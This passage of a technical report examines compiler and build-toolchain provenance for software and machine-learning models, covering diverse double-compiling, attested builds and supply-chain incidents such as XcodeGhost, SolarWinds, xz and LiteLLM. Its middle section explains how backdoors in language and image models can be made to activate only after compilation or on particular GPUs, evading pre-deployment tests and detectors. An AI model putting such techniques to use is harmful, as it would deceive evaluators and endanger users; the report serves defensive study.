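Wheeler used an automated theorem prover to show that, under formal versions of these assumptions, a match means that A corresponds exactly to its source. A match doesn't mean the source is harmless, so somebody still has to review the source of both A and P. A mismatch proves only that at least one assumption is false, and the cause may be an attack or a timestamp.

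Wheeler's largest test used gcc 3.0.4 as A and Intel's C compiler as T. The results did not match at first, and after a long search Wheeler found the cause. The gcc documentation described a full rebuild, but the build scripts copied one library from an earlier stage instead of recompiling it, so the finished compiler contained code from two compilers. After Wheeler corrected the process for both builds, the results were identical bit for bit. A build record based on gcc's documentation would have been wrong about how that library was built.

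To defeat the test, an attacker has to plant code with exactly the same effect in T or its environment. This is difficult because the tester can choose T late, keep it secret or repeat the test with several compilers. An attacker might instead put malicious code in the source of one release and remove it from the next, leaving it only in the binaries. Wheeler therefore recommends testing every release, or at least at unpredictable intervals.

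Malka and colleagues object that the method varies the compiler but not strip, so a tampered copy of strip would process both sides of the comparison. To cover such cases, Wheeler had proposed that testers treat linkers, libraries and even the operating system as parts of the compiler under test, and rebuild them all in a separate environment. This broader test could catch a tampered copy of strip, but only if the tester includes strip in it. A complete record of the tools in the build would help the tester decide what to include.

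The chat company could apply the method to gcc, with Clang as T, but not to nvcc, because NVIDIA does not publish nvcc's source code.

### Bootstrappable builds

Diverse double-compiling still requires a compiler that the tester trusts. The Bootstrappable Builds project instead tries to shrink the seed, the set of ready-made binaries at the start of the chain. The NixOS seed contains about twenty programs, including a C compiler. According to Malka and colleagues, GNU Guix, another Linux distribution, has reduced its seed to a few hundred bytes. Guix uses this seed to build very simple tools from source, then uses each set of tools to build a more capable one until it has a complete toolchain.

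A specialist can check a seed program of a few hundred bytes instruction by instruction, which is impractical for a modern compiler of many megabytes. *Reproducible Builds and Insights from an Independent Verifier for Arch Linux* (2025) presents building a compiler up from such a seed as a way to close the gap that reproducible builds leave when nobody can verify the compiler. Recursive provenance can then end in something people can read rather than in an old compiler of uncertain origin. Users still have to trust the processor and operating system on which they run the seed.

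### SLSA's draft Build Environment track

SLSA's existing build levels assume that the build platform is trustworthy and do not require checks of the machine that runs the compiler. The *Build Environment track* would add three levels of evidence about that machine.

| Level | What happens | Tampering it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The build platform checks signed provenance for the build image before starting it | Changes to the image between its creation and its use |
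| 2 | The underlying cloud system also measures the image's kernel, file system and other parts at start-up, and a signed statement links the result to the build | Changes that somebody makes through the build platform's control software |
| 3 | Trusted hardware also measures the host system, and the build runs in protected memory | Interference by the host's software or by somebody with its administrators' credentials |

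At level 1, a compiler that arrives inside an image would at least come with a record of how the image was built, though that record might not list gcc.

The draft assumes "full trust in the software that comes with the build image", and in anything the build installs later. If an image contains Thompson's compiler or the malicious copy of tar, every check still succeeds, even at level 3, because the image's producer calculates the expected measurements from that same image. The evidence correctly shows that the build ran in the expected image, but not whether the tools in that image are malicious.

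SLSA advises image producers to manage vulnerabilities in their images' contents and suggests that platforms could also analyse each image's SBOM. These steps can find a tool with a known flaw but are unlikely to find a hidden backdoor. SLSA's maintainers may add a fourth level with hardware-backed checks during the build. Such checks could reveal that somebody swapped the compiler partway through, but not that the original compiler was malicious.

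### Builds and training on trusted hardware

Level 3 depends on a trusted execution environment, in which the processor shields a running program from the rest of the machine and its administrators. The hardware can also sign a measurement of the software that started there. Researchers have used this to let people verify a build without repeating it.

In the system by Hugenroth and colleagues, each build starts a fresh protected virtual machine from a public image. A small supervising program records the digest of the source code before any of the project's build commands run. The build then runs in a sandbox inside the virtual machine, so a malicious build script can't change the recorded digest. When the build finishes, the hardware signs a statement covering the image, the source code and the output. The prototype's image includes the compilers, so the image's measurement also identifies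 the toolchain.

They tested the system on 11 projects, including the Linux kernel, the Clang compiler and five Debian packages that nobody had yet made reproducible. With it, building all 11 took 1 hour 34 minutes instead of 1 hour 22 minutes, or 14 percent longer. A more strongly isolated sandbox raised the increase to 62 percent. Starting the virtual machine added about 42 seconds per build, which an operator could avoid by keeping some machines ready. These delays seem modest for a release build, and the developers did not have to change any source code.

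The hardware can't detect a malicious compiler. Hugenroth and colleagues write that a backdoored toolchain could invalidate trust in the output, so they want verifiable provenance for every tool. They also publish the signed statements in a log that nobody can alter unnoticed. If somebody later finds a malicious compiler, users can look up everything built with it and reject those files. They recommend making the first image reproducible and bootstrapping it from as little code as possible.

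They also suggest running the same reproducible build on protected machines from several hardware vendors. If the outputs match, users have to trust only one of the vendors, without having to decide which. But all the machines would still use the same compiler.

Later systems try to make the builder easier to check. *Kettle* (2026) describes a system whose own releases are reproducible. *Attestable Audit* (2026) applies attested builds to private source code. The public sees a digest of the source and a measurement of the output, but not the source or the output themselves. The builder must be open source and reproducible, or its binaries must be public. A supplier such as NVIDIA could use this approach to prove, without publishing the code, that a library came from a particular version of its source, such as one an outside auditor had reviewed.

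*Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) extends the idea to machine learning. The system calculates digests of the data, code, framework and model at each stage, runs the work in a trusted execution environment and signs a record of each change to the model. Digests link these records, much as they link the chat company's three records.

The prototype fine-tuned BERT, an older language model, and BGE reranker, which orders search results. In preliminary tests, the prototype increased training time by less than 8 percent. It used Intel technology that protects work on the main processor, and Spoczynski and colleagues acknowledge that supporting GPU attestation remained difficult. The chat company fine-tunes on eight GPUs, so attestation limited to the main processor would leave out most of the arithmetic.

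### Compiled libraries and model weights

All four kinds of evidence can apply to a compiled library such as attention_kernels.so. Another organisation can try to reproduce the file exactly from the same source, image and settings, and can investigate any difference.

Developers rarely reproduce a large model's weights bit for bit. Computers round the results of floating-point arithmetic, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. GPUs perform many additions in parallel, and the order of those additions may vary between runs. Training feeds each result into the next step, so tiny differences can grow. A difference in weights between two training runs is therefore not enough on its own to show tampering.

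For the same reason, diverse double-compiling doesn't work for training. It works for gcc because a deterministic compiler produces the same output whichever correct compiler built it, whereas a training program's output can depend on the compiler used. If the engineers compile PyTorch with a second compiler, that compiler may merge a multiplication and an addition into one operation, which rounds once instead of twice. The trained weights may then differ even though both compilers are free of malicious code.

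Testers could accept similar weights, or models that give similar answers, but Wheeler warns that it can be extremely difficult to show that a difference is harmless when an attacker may have caused it. An attacker could try to keep a backdoor's effect on the weights within the permitted difference, or make the backdoor respond only to inputs that the testers don't try.

For chat-model.safetensors, the company can therefore offer signed digests, provenance and perhaps an attestation from trusted hardware. These can show which data, code and libraries went into the training run, but anyone who receives the model has to trust the systems that produced the evidence. The company can reduce the need for that trust by training with reproducible libraries, so that others can at least check the compiled code that did the arithmetic, except in closed libraries such as cuDNN.

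## Experiments in which the toolchain changed a model's behaviour

A model can pass its buyer's tests and then behave differently once compiled for production, even though its weights are the same. Researchers have caused this deliberately by planting backdoors with hidden triggers that work only in the compiled model. They have also measured accidental changes, some of which shift benchmark scores by several points. Testing a model under one toolchain therefore does not fully test it under another. The backdoor experiments can't show how often real attackers use this method.

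### A malicious model compiler

A backdoor in a model is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as a certain pattern of pixels or words. Attackers usually plant backdoors by tampering with the training data or the weights, so most detection methods check those.

In *ImpNet*, Clifford, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) altered TVM, a widely used model compiler, to insert a backdoor into the models it compiled. The backdoor consists of a few added operations that check each input for a trigger and, if they find it, replace the model's answer with one the attacker chose. The attack applies Thompson's idea to neural networks, although this compiler doesn't copy its malicious code into later compilers.

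In tests on image and text models, the backdoor worked every time the trigger was present, and accuracy on normal inputs did not fall. The text trigger was a rare pattern in the spacing of ordinary words, and a search of Wikipedia found no example of it.

Checks made before compilation can't find this backdoor, because it isn't there yet. The training data is clean, and the compiler never changes the weights. Tests of the compiled model with normal inputs will almost certainly miss it too, because they won't include the trigger.

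The compiled program does contain traces of the attack. When Clifford and colleagues decompiled an infected text model, they found about 600 extra lines in a function of roughly 12,000 lines, within a program several times as long. However, they knew what to look for, and an attacker who distributes compiled models could disguise the names of the added functions. Clifford and colleagues also considered running every input twice, the second time with a little random noise to disrupt any trigger. This would double the computation, and a sturdier trigger might survive the noise.

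Clifford and colleagues concluded that only provenance for the whole process, including the compiler, would reliably stop the attack. A build record could provide some of this provenance, since the compiler's digest would expose a replaced copy of TVM. But they also describe an attacker who gets malicious code accepted into the official compiler, for example as support for a new chip, and neither a digest nor provenance would reveal that code.

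### Why the order of additions matters

Later attacks work with official, unmodified compilers. They exploit the way computers round numbers.

Many language models use BF16, a number format that takes up only 16 bits. In BF16, the next number after 1.0 is 1.0078125, so the computer has to round anything in between to one of the two. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, give an example with the numbers 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1.0:

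| Order of addition | After the first step | Final result |
|---|---|---|
| (0.0016 + 0.0027) + 1.0 | About 0.0043 | 1.0078125 |
| (0.0016 + 1.0) + 0.0027 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The exact answer is 1.0043, which is slightly closer to 1.0078125 than to 1.0. In the first row, the two small numbers are added together first, and their sum is large enough to round the result up. In the second row, each is added to 1.0 separately and is too small to change it. FP32, a 32-bit format with much finer steps, gives the same result in both orders here, but it can still give different results for other numbers, such as 0.1, -0.1 and 0.2.

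A GPU computes each long sum in a neural network by splitting it among many small processing units and then combining their partial sums. The kernel determines how the numbers are grouped, and a model compiler can change the grouping when it merges operations or chooses another kernel.

A different GPU can have the same effect. In *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors*, Möller, Imgrund and colleagues (2026) ran a short PyTorch calculation equivalent to adding 0.0001 ten thousand times, which should give exactly 1. An NVIDIA A100 gave about 0.99999994 and an H100 about 0.99999905, because the software selected different kernels for the two chips.

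The small numerical differences introduced by compilation rarely change an ordinary image classifier's predictions. In *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2025) compared three classifiers before and after compilation with torch.compile, TVM and ONNX Runtime, on a CPU and a GPU, using 100 random test images for each combination. Compilation always changed the numerical outputs, by less than a millionth, but never changed the predicted label.

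### Backdoors that appear when an official compiler runs

Chen and colleagues then showed that an attacker can train a model to react to such tiny differences. In their scenario, the attacker publishes a model, and the victim tests it, compiles it with an official compiler and deploys it. The attacker has prepared the model so that certain internal values fall on one side of a threshold in the original model and on the other side in the compiled one when the trigger is present. The later layers turn this small difference into a wrong answer.

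The researchers attacked six image classifiers with the same three compilers, again on a CPU and a GPU. Before compilation, the trigger produced the attacker's chosen label about as often as random guessing would. After compilation, it did so 96.6 to 100 percent of the time. The original and compiled models agreed on at least 99.9 percent of normal images. The attack also worked with TensorRT on one small classifier, and it succeeded in 99 percent of cases on the text models BERT and RoBERTa.

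Four backdoor detectors gave the original models scores similar to those of clean models, which is reasonable because the trigger has no effect on the originals. The researchers did not run the detectors on the compiled models, so the experiment doesn't show whether a scan after compilation would find the backdoor.

The backdoor could also be aimed at a single combination of compiler and processor. A model prepared for torch.compile on a GPU gave the attacker's label in 99.8 percent of triggered cases in that setup. With torch.compile on a CPU, or with either of the other two compilers, it gave that label only as often as random guessing would. A buyer who tests a compiled model on a different kind of processor could therefore miss the attack.

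In a separate test, Chen and colleagues compiled 100 of the most downloaded models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, and searched for inputs that the original and compiled versions labelled differently. They found such inputs for 31 models and called the patterns in them "natural triggers". This is much weaker evidence of danger than the planted backdoors. The search started from images adjusted until the model's two highest-scoring labels were almost tied, and it counted any change of label, not just a change to one an attacker wanted. The results do show that testing a model on ordinary images can't establish that compilation will never change its answers.

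Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Trusted Weights, Treacherous Optimizations?*, extended the attack to seven language models with roughly 1 to 8 billion parameters. Their backdoor needs both a trigger in the prompt and an optimised way of running the model. Without optimisation, PyTorch runs a model's operations one at a time, which developers call eager mode and often use for testing. The researchers tried three optimisations on four tasks with two possible answers each:

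| Optimisation | What it changes | Average attack success |
|---|---|---|
| TorchInductor | Merges operations and generates new kernels | 85.1% |
| CUDA Graphs | Replays a saved sequence of GPU operations to reduce delays | 61.7% |
| INT8 quantization | Rounds the model's numbers to 8-bit integers | 95.4% |

These averages probably overstate the attack's effect, because some unmodified models already gave the answer the attacker wanted. On the medical task, the original Llama-3.2-1B did so for every triggered prompt. The results for judging whether a film review is positive are easier to interpret, because six of the seven original models never gave the attacker's answer. The backdoored versions of those six gave it in 64 to 100 percent of triggered cases under TorchInductor.

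A chat company that tested a downloaded model in eager mode and then served it with vLLM would be a realistic target for a backdoor attack. When Wang and colleagues moved backdoors prepared for TorchInductor to vLLM, the average success rate fell to 55.3 percent. The rate was still at least 50 percent in 17 of 28 combinations of model and task, so an attacker wouldn't need to know the company's exact setup.

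A change of GPU can activate a backdoor even if the software stays the same. Möller and colleagues altered three image classifiers so that a chosen image received different labels on two NVIDIA GPUs. They tested five GPU setups, and average success was at least 94 percent in every comparison but one. The exception was between an ordinary A100 and a virtual section of an A100 on one classifier, where the results were identical bit for bit. Their method works for one or a few selected images. *FloatDoor* (2026) describes a broader attack on language models, in which training can amplify the numerical differences between platforms into a signal inside the model that is available for any input.

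### What records can do about these backdoors

In the attacks on official compilers, every tool is genuine, so even a perfect build record would contain no sign of the attack.

If the chat company evaluates the compiled model on an H100 with TorchInductor, it can compare the record of that test with the record from its production servers. If the GPU, compiler version or settings differ, the production setup still needs testing. But this comparison can't find a backdoor if the testers don't know the trigger.

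Further training on clean data is a more direct defence, but its results are mixed. Wang and colleagues used it to cut the success rate of their language-model backdoor to 2 percent or less. A single training step removed most of the GPU-triggered backdoors that Möller and colleagues planted. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, however, fine-tuning reduced the success rate from about 100 percent to between 5 and 24 percent, still well above random guessing. The chat company fine-tunes its downloaded model anyway, but it shouldn't assume that ordinary fine-tuning works as well as training designed to remove a backdoor.

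The record would help the company trace the affected servers once somebody discovers the backdoor, as it would with a malicious compiler. None of these experiments measured how much time that would save.

### Accidental changes in language models' answers

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Before each one, it calculates a probability for every possible token. The simplest way to choose, greedy decoding, always picks the most likely token. It involves no deliberate randomness, so many people expect it to give the same answer every time.

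Rounding can change a model's answer when two tokens have nearly equal probabilities. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, one run gave "know" a probability of 49.75 percent and "have" 43.91 percent. Another run gave "have" 46.65 percent and "know" 46.64 percent, so the two runs picked different words. Each later token depends on the ones before it, so one different word can lead to a completely different answer.

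Yuan and colleagues ran four language models with vLLM in 12 configurations, combining two GPU types, two or four GPUs, and batch sizes (the number of prompts processed together) of 8, 16 and 32. The largest effect was on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a model that writes out long reasoning before it answers. In BF16, its accuracy on the AIME'24 mathematics contest had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the configurations.

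That figure is an extreme case. AIME'24 has only 30 questions, so one extra correct answer raises the score by more than 3 points. On MATH500, which has 500 questions, the same model's standard deviation was 1.04 points. With FP32, the standard deviation fell to zero on AIME'24 and 0.12 points on MATH500. The researchers recommend FP32 for anyone who reports a single run with greedy decoding. They also developed a version of vLLM that limits the extra memory this needs by storing the weights in 16 bits but calculating in 32 bits.

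In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) compared five inference engines (programs, such as vLLM, that run a finished model), with Hugging Face's Transformers library as a reference. They tested five models with 4 to 30 billion parameters on four benchmarks. They kept the weights, prompts and number format the same, and ran every test on one H100 GPU with one prompt at a time.

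The largest gap was 16.6 points, for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The model scored 78.5 percent with Transformers and 61.9 percent with the Ollama engine. For Qwen3 4B, the highest and lowest scores across the software tested differed by only 0.4 points on the same benchmark.

The largest gap came mainly from a default setting in Ollama rather than from rounding. Ollama penalised the model for repeating tokens, which is a handicap in mathematics, where the same numbers often recur. Turning the penalty off raised the score by 11.7 points. Ollama also added an extra token to the start of the prompt, and removing it raised the score by 7.4 points in a separate test. A record can include these default settings, but an engineer who writes down only settings that were deliberately changed will leave them out.

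After Pape and colleagues corrected such defaults, smaller differences remained. Engines often save the calculations for the start of a prompt and reuse them when another prompt begins the same way. Turning this feature off in Ollama changed the DeepSeek model's score on a science benchmark by 3.5 points, or 7 of 198 questions. In other combinations it had almost no effect, and no optimisation consistently raised or lowered scores.

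The choice of engine also affected safety. The share of attempts that got the DeepSeek model to comply with harmful requests varied by 8.9 percentage points between engines. A developer who tests a model's safety with one engine therefore can't assume that a customer who uses another will get the same result.

These results are stronger evidence for recording the engine's name and settings than for recording its exact version, because Pape and colleagues used only one version of each engine and so did not measure how much an update would change the scores.

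Even an engine's name and version may not identify the code that ran. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, kept the same engine and changed only its attention backend, the code that relates each token to the others. This changed the generated text for 39 to 55 percent of prompts. Different text doesn't necessarily mean a worse answer, and Verma measures the two separately. But anyone who wants to reproduce the exact text needs to know which attention backend the engine used.

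Compiler bugs are a better reason to record versions, because a company can then find the models that a faulty version compiled. *Demystifying the Silence of Correctness Bugs in PyTorch Compiler* (2026) examines 296 bug reports that PyTorch's developers marked as high priority between April 2024 and April 2025. Of these, 138 concerned torch.compile, and incorrect output from compiled models was the second most common symptom. A faulty compiler also affected answers from Anthropic's models in 2025.

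### Causes that toolchain data leaves out

Some of the largest effects in these experiments came from conditions that are not part of the toolchain.

| What changed | Where a record could show it |
|---|---|
| Model compiler or attention backend | Toolchain data, if it names the option the engine selected |
| An engine's default penalty for repetition | Toolchain data, if it includes default settings |
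| Number format, such as BF16 or FP32 | The serving configuration |
| GPU type and number of GPUs | A separate hardware entry |
| Batch size at run time | A log from the running service |
| Maximum length of an answer | The configuration of the test or service |

Batch size is the hardest of these to record. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) identifies it as the factor that makes results vary when a model runs on a single GPU, because the other prompts in a batch can change the order of operations. In the chat service, the batch depends on how many people are sending messages at that moment. The company can record its maximum batch size at release, but it would have to log the actual batch for each request to investigate a particular answer.

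The maximum length of an answer can affect a score far more than the choice of compiler. When Verma tested Qwen3-8B on GSM8K, it scored 0.08 percent with a limit of 8 tokens, which cut off every answer, and 93.18 percent with a limit of 1,024. The score also depended on the program used to extract the final answer. When Verma applied three such programs to the same saved text, accuracy ranged from 54.6 to 90.4 percent.

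Missing version records can make a result impossible to explain later. *Dataset-Level Metrics Mask Non-Determinism* (2026) compares H100 and A100 GPUs using diffusion language models, which refine a whole passage in several steps instead of writing it from left to right. The plan specified CUDA 12.3 and Python 3.10.18, but the saved results did not include these versions for every run. In three sets of older tests, the batch size had also changed, so the researchers could not attribute the differences to the factor they meant to study.

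### Checking a training run by repeating it

A customer may want proof that a supplier trained a model with the data and code it declared. An independent auditor could repeat the training and compare the weights. But rounding can differ between types of GPU, so an honest supplier's weights may not match the auditor's, and a dishonest supplier could blame any mismatch on rounding.

*Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) describes a way for two parties to train a model on different GPUs and get exactly the same weights. Both parties calculate with more precision than the final weights need, then round the intermediate results, which removes most of the differences between their GPUs' results.

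The two parties can still get different results when a value lies close to the point where rounding changes direction. If both round to whole numbers, and one GPU calculates 1.4999 while the other calculates 1.5001, the first result becomes 1 and the second becomes 2. The supplier therefore tells the auditor which way it rounded values near such a point, and the auditor rounds them the same way.

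With this method, Srivastava and colleagues exactly repeated full training and fine-tuning of the image classifier ResNet-50 and the language model GPT-2 across three types of NVIDIA GPU: the A40, the Titan XP and the RTX 2080 Ti. An exact repeat needs the same precision, rounding, starting weights, data order and random values, but not the same type of GPU.

These experiments varied the GPU, so they don't show that an auditor could use a different version of PyTorch. The auditor would be safest starting from the same training image, which they can identify by the digest in the supplier's record.

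Later experiments suggest that higher precision alone is not enough. Yuan and colleagues still found small differences between some FP32 runs, even though they only ran finished models. Möller and colleagues' backdoors also worked in FP32, and some of them could distinguish an ordinary A100 from a virtual section of one. An auditor who doesn't use the rounding method may therefore need to match more than the GPU's name.

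The experiment used the 117-million-parameter version of GPT-2, which is about one-sixtieth the size of a 7-billion-parameter model. Srivastava and colleagues report that their method needs much less storage and time than systems based on cryptographic proofs, but the auditor still has to repeat the training. For the chat company's fine-tuned model, the auditor would need comparable hardware and a log of rounding decisions that the model's current record doesn't contain.

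## What past incidents show about the value of the record

Attackers have usually changed the files a compiler read or the systems around it, rather than the compiler itself. In most of the best-documented cases, an accurate record of the compiler's name and version would have looked normal during the attack. Digests and build provenance would have revealed more. The version record was most useful when the compiler itself had a fault, because developers then had to find the software it had compiled.

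### Altered copies of Xcode

The closest real case to Thompson's attack is XcodeGhost, discovered in September 2015. iPhone developers build their apps with Xcode, Apple's package of compilers and other tools. The installer was nearly 3 GB, and downloads from Apple's servers could be very slow in China, so some developers there got it elsewhere. According to Palo Alto Networks' *Novel Malware XcodeGhost Modifies Xcode, Infects Apple iOS Apps*, someone had posted links on popular developer forums to copies on Baidu's file-sharing service. All the copies of versions 6.1 to 6.4 contained malicious files.

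The main malicious file in XcodeGhost was an object file, which is compiled code that a linker can join to a program. The attacker named it after CoreServices, an Apple component that nearly all complex apps use, and put it in a folder that Xcode searches by default. The linker then added the malicious code to developers' apps, although their source code was clean. Infected apps collected details such as the phone's type, language and country and sent them to the attacker. Apple's reviewers let at least two of these apps into the App Store. Palo Alto Networks' *More Details on the XcodeGhost Malware and Affected iOS Apps* later reported more than 39 infected apps, including WeChat, with potentially hundreds of millions of users.

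iOS apps include a small file that names the version of Xcode that built them. In an infected release of the music app NetEase Cloud Music, this file gave "Xcode 6.4 (6E35b)", just as it would have for a genuine copy. Apple's reviewers and NetEase's own engineers could have read the entry without seeing anything wrong.

The altered installer had a different digest from Apple's, and Palo Alto Networks published the SHA-256 digests of two infected installers. A developer who had recorded the installer's digest with each release could have searched for these values straight away, while one who had recorded only the version number, "6.4", would have had to find the old installer to compute its digest.

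A digest can reveal tampering only if it covers the files that were added or changed. The attacker added files to Xcode and apparently didn't change the compiler, so a digest of the compiler alone would probably have matched Apple's. In the chat company's record for attention_kernels.so, the digest of cc1plus would miss an attack like this, but the digest of the whole build image would catch it. Palo Alto Networks also warned that malware on a developer's Mac could add the same file to a genuine copy of Xcode after installation. The installer's digest would then still be correct, and only a check of the installed folder would reveal the change.

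Developers could have prevented the infection without a record, because Apple signs Xcode and the altered copies fail the signature check. Apple's *Validating Your Version of Xcode* (2015), published days after the discovery, gives a one-line command for the check and tells developers whose copy fails it to download a clean one and recompile their apps. A record would have helped afterwards by showing which earlier releases they had built with the bad copy.

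### Genuine compilers with altered inputs

SolarWinds makes Orion, a program that companies and much of the US government used to manage their networks. CrowdStrike's *SUNSPOT* analyses the malware that attackers installed on the company's build server. It worked as follows:

1. Every second, it checked whether MsBuild.exe, Microsoft's build tool, was running.
2. If MsBuild was building Orion, the malware replaced one source file, InventoryManager.cs, with a version that contained a backdoor.
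3. The genuine compiler compiled the altered file with the rest of Orion.
4. When MsBuild finished, the malware put the original file back.

According to Krebs on Security (2021), the attackers tried the method with test code in October 2019 and were inserting the real backdoor by February 2020. SolarWinds signed the resulting software and sent it to customers as updates. The attack became public only in December 2020.

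During those months, a build record would have listed the genuine MsBuild, its correct digest, the usual settings and the right source revision. A digest of the source code taken before or after the build would not have revealed the change, because the file was clean at both times. To detect it, the build platform would have had to measure each file as the compiler read it. The attackers also disabled compiler warnings around their own code to keep warnings out of the build log, so treating warnings as errors, an example NIST gives, would probably not have stopped the build.

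An independent rebuild could have exposed the backdoor in SolarWinds' Orion software if the build had been reproducible. A record of the toolchain would have helped the company repeat the build on a separate machine.

In the attack on xz Utils, a set of compression tools included in most Linux distributions, the compiler again compiled its inputs faithfully. Freund (2024), in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, reported that releases 5.6.0 and 5.6.1 contained a backdoor that affected remote logins. Freund had noticed that logins used a lot of processor time, and in a test a failed login took 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3.

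The attacker hid most of the malicious code in the project's public repository, in files that looked like test data. The line that activated it was only in the release archives, the packaged copies of the source code that distributions download. When somebody built the library from an archive, a hidden script changed the build instructions so that the compiled library included the attacker's code.

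A distribution that recorded its compiler would have seen its usual gcc and linker, and the archive's digest would have matched that of the copy everyone else downloaded. Comparing the archive's contents with the repository was the useful check, but projects often add generated files to their archives, so an extra line might not have looked suspicious.

Toolchain data became more useful once Freund had published the script's conditions. The script acted only on Debian or RPM package builds for x86-64 Linux that used gcc and the GNU linker. A distribution with good records could have used these conditions to decide which copies to examine first. It would have needed to record more than the compiler's version, because the script recognised an RPM build partly from an environment variable. Because of the packaging condition, anyone who compiled the same source by hand with the same gcc would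 have got a clean library. Freund suspected that the attacker added this condition to hinder investigators.

### What provenance added in the Ultralytics attack

Ultralytics publishes a Python library for recognising objects in images. In December 2024, an attacker released four malicious versions that installed a program for mining cryptocurrency. Schneier on Security's *Ultralytics Supply-Chain Attack* reports that the library had been downloaded almost 60 million times. *Ultralytics Python Package Compromise Deploys Cryptominer* (Schulz, Tracey and colleagues, 2024) reports that the malicious versions were available for more than 12 hours.

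The attacker used two methods. For the first releases, they exploited the project's GitHub Actions workflow and planted files in the cache that its builds used. The official workflow then built and published the malicious packages from the official repository. Provenance for these packages would have passed a check of the repository and workflow, and a list of the tools used would have looked normal.

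The provenance still helped the investigation. Ultralytics used Trusted Publishing, a system in which PyPI, the main public package index for Python, accepts releases directly from a project's build workflow without a stored password. The publishing tool also attaches a signed attestation to each package. PyPI's *Supply-chain attack analysis* (2024) explains that these attestations showed the first packages had come through the workflow. The malicious code therefore had to be in the source repository or have entered during the build, which narrowed the search and eventually led investigators to the cache.

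The attacker published the second set of releases with an old access token that the project had never revoked. Investigators could tell that these packages had bypassed the workflow because they had no attestations and matched nothing in the repository.

This is the best evidence among these incidents that build provenance helps people during an attack. But the useful information was the workflow's identity, and a compiler's version would have added nothing. The attestations also didn't protect people who installed the packages. PyPI expected them to provide that protection only once installation tools began comparing each release's provenance with the provenance expected for that project.

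### Trivy and LiteLLM in 2026

In March 2026, attackers used a security tool to reach an AI package. The tool, Trivy, is an open-source scanner from Aqua Security that checks software for known vulnerabilities. Many projects run it automatically in their builds, often through trivy-action, a ready-made step for GitHub Actions. Projects usually request such a step by a version tag, which, like a container tag, can be moved to point to different code.

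According to Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026), an attacker with stolen credentials moved 76 of trivy-action's 77 version tags to malicious code on 19 March. They also released a malicious version of Trivy itself, 0.69.4. The malicious code in trivy-action stole passwords and keys from the build machine and then ran the normal scan, so users saw the output they expected. The attacker also copied the original author's name, date and description for each tag.

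A project that logged its version of trivy-action would have recorded the same version number before and after the attack, because only the digest of the commit (the exact revision of the code) had changed. OSV's *CVE-2026-33634* (2026), an entry in a public vulnerability database, advises projects that used tags to search their build logs from 19 and 20 March. Projects that had requested a safe commit by its digest mostly avoided the problem.

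Some projects that had fixed trivy-action to an old commit were an exception. Docker's *CVE-2026-33634* explains that commits from before 9 April 2025 fetched a second step, setup-trivy, without fixing its commit. The attacker had moved that step's tags too. These projects ran the genuine trivy-action they had recorded, but it downloaded a malicious copy of setup-trivy, which they had not recorded.

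One victim of the Trivy attack was LiteLLM, a Python library that gives programs one interface to many companies' language models. It has more than 95 million downloads a month, according to Mozilla.ai's *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain*. In *Security Townhall Updates*, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, describe what they believe happened. The project's automated system ran Trivy without pinning its version, in the environment that held the credentials for publishing releases. The malicious Trivy stole these credentials, and on 24 March the attacker used them to upload two versions of LiteLLM directly to PyPI. PyPI quarantined the packages after about 40 minutes. Coopersmith (2026) linked the two attacks the same day in *litellm pypi packages compromised, infostealer added*, a post to a public mailing list.

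According to CircleCI's *Reminder* (2026), one of the two compromised versions of LiteLLM contained a file that ran whenever any Python interpreter started on the machine, even if the program never used LiteLLM. The interpreter was genuine, so its version and digest would have been correct. Researchers discovered the attack because a bug in the malware made it keep starting copies of itself until their system crashed, according to Integrity360's *When security scanners become the weapon* (2026).

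A list of the compilers and interpreters used to make LiteLLM would have left out the scanner Trivy, because a scanner contributes nothing to the finished package. NIST uses "toolchain" more broadly, to include scanners. A log of every program that ran in the release environment, with each program's digest, would have helped LiteLLM's engineers determine whether the malicious version of Trivy had run there.

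LiteLLM also had less provenance data than Ultralytics. It published with stored credentials and began moving to Trusted Publishing only after the attack, so a missing attestation probably would not have distinguished the malicious versions from legitimate ones.

### Searching for a bad version when logs are missing

LiteLLM's users needed to know whether any of their builds had installed version 1.82.7 or 1.82.8. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) includes two scripts by a community member that download a company's GitHub or GitLab build logs from a set period, search them for those version numbers, and list the jobs that installed a bad version.

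If a log is missing, for example because the company deleted it, the scripts skip the job without a warning. A company that had lost all its logs could get the message "No matches found". The default search period also ends at 12:44 UTC, while LiteLLM's warning covers installations until 16:00. Both problems are easy to fix, but they show that a search can appear clean when evidence is missing. A better script would list the jobs it could not check.

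LiteLLM also checked its earlier releases. Its engineers calculated the digest of each published package, searched the contents for signs of the attack and compared them with the corresponding commit in the repository. All 20 PyPI releases they listed matched. This comparison is relatively simple for a package that is mostly Python source code. To do the same for a compiled library such as attention_kernels.so, they would have had to rebuild each release with its original compiler and settings.

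### Finding programs compiled with a flawed gcc

The weakness in gcc's stack protection on 64-bit Arm processors became public in September 2023 as CVE-2023-4039 in CVE, the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. Suckevicz (2023), in *CVE-2023-4039 gcc*, explains that gcc put local arrays sized at run time on the wrong side of the canary, so an overlong input could overwrite the return address without changing the canary.

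The flaw was in every gcc release up to then. Updating the compiler doesn't repair programs it has already compiled, so developers concerned about the flaw have to recompile them. MITRE's *CVE-2023-4039* (2023) limits the problem to programs that contain such arrays and were compiled for 64-bit Arm with an unpatched gcc and the stack-protection option.

An attacker can benefit only if the program also has a separate bug that lets an input overflow one of those arrays. The gcc project therefore regards the flaw as a missed hardening bug and not a vulnerability by itself, according to OpenCVE's *CVE-2023-4039* (2023). Red Hat closed its own report as "not a bug". Many companies could reasonably have decided not to recompile anything, but they would still have needed to know which programs the decision covered.

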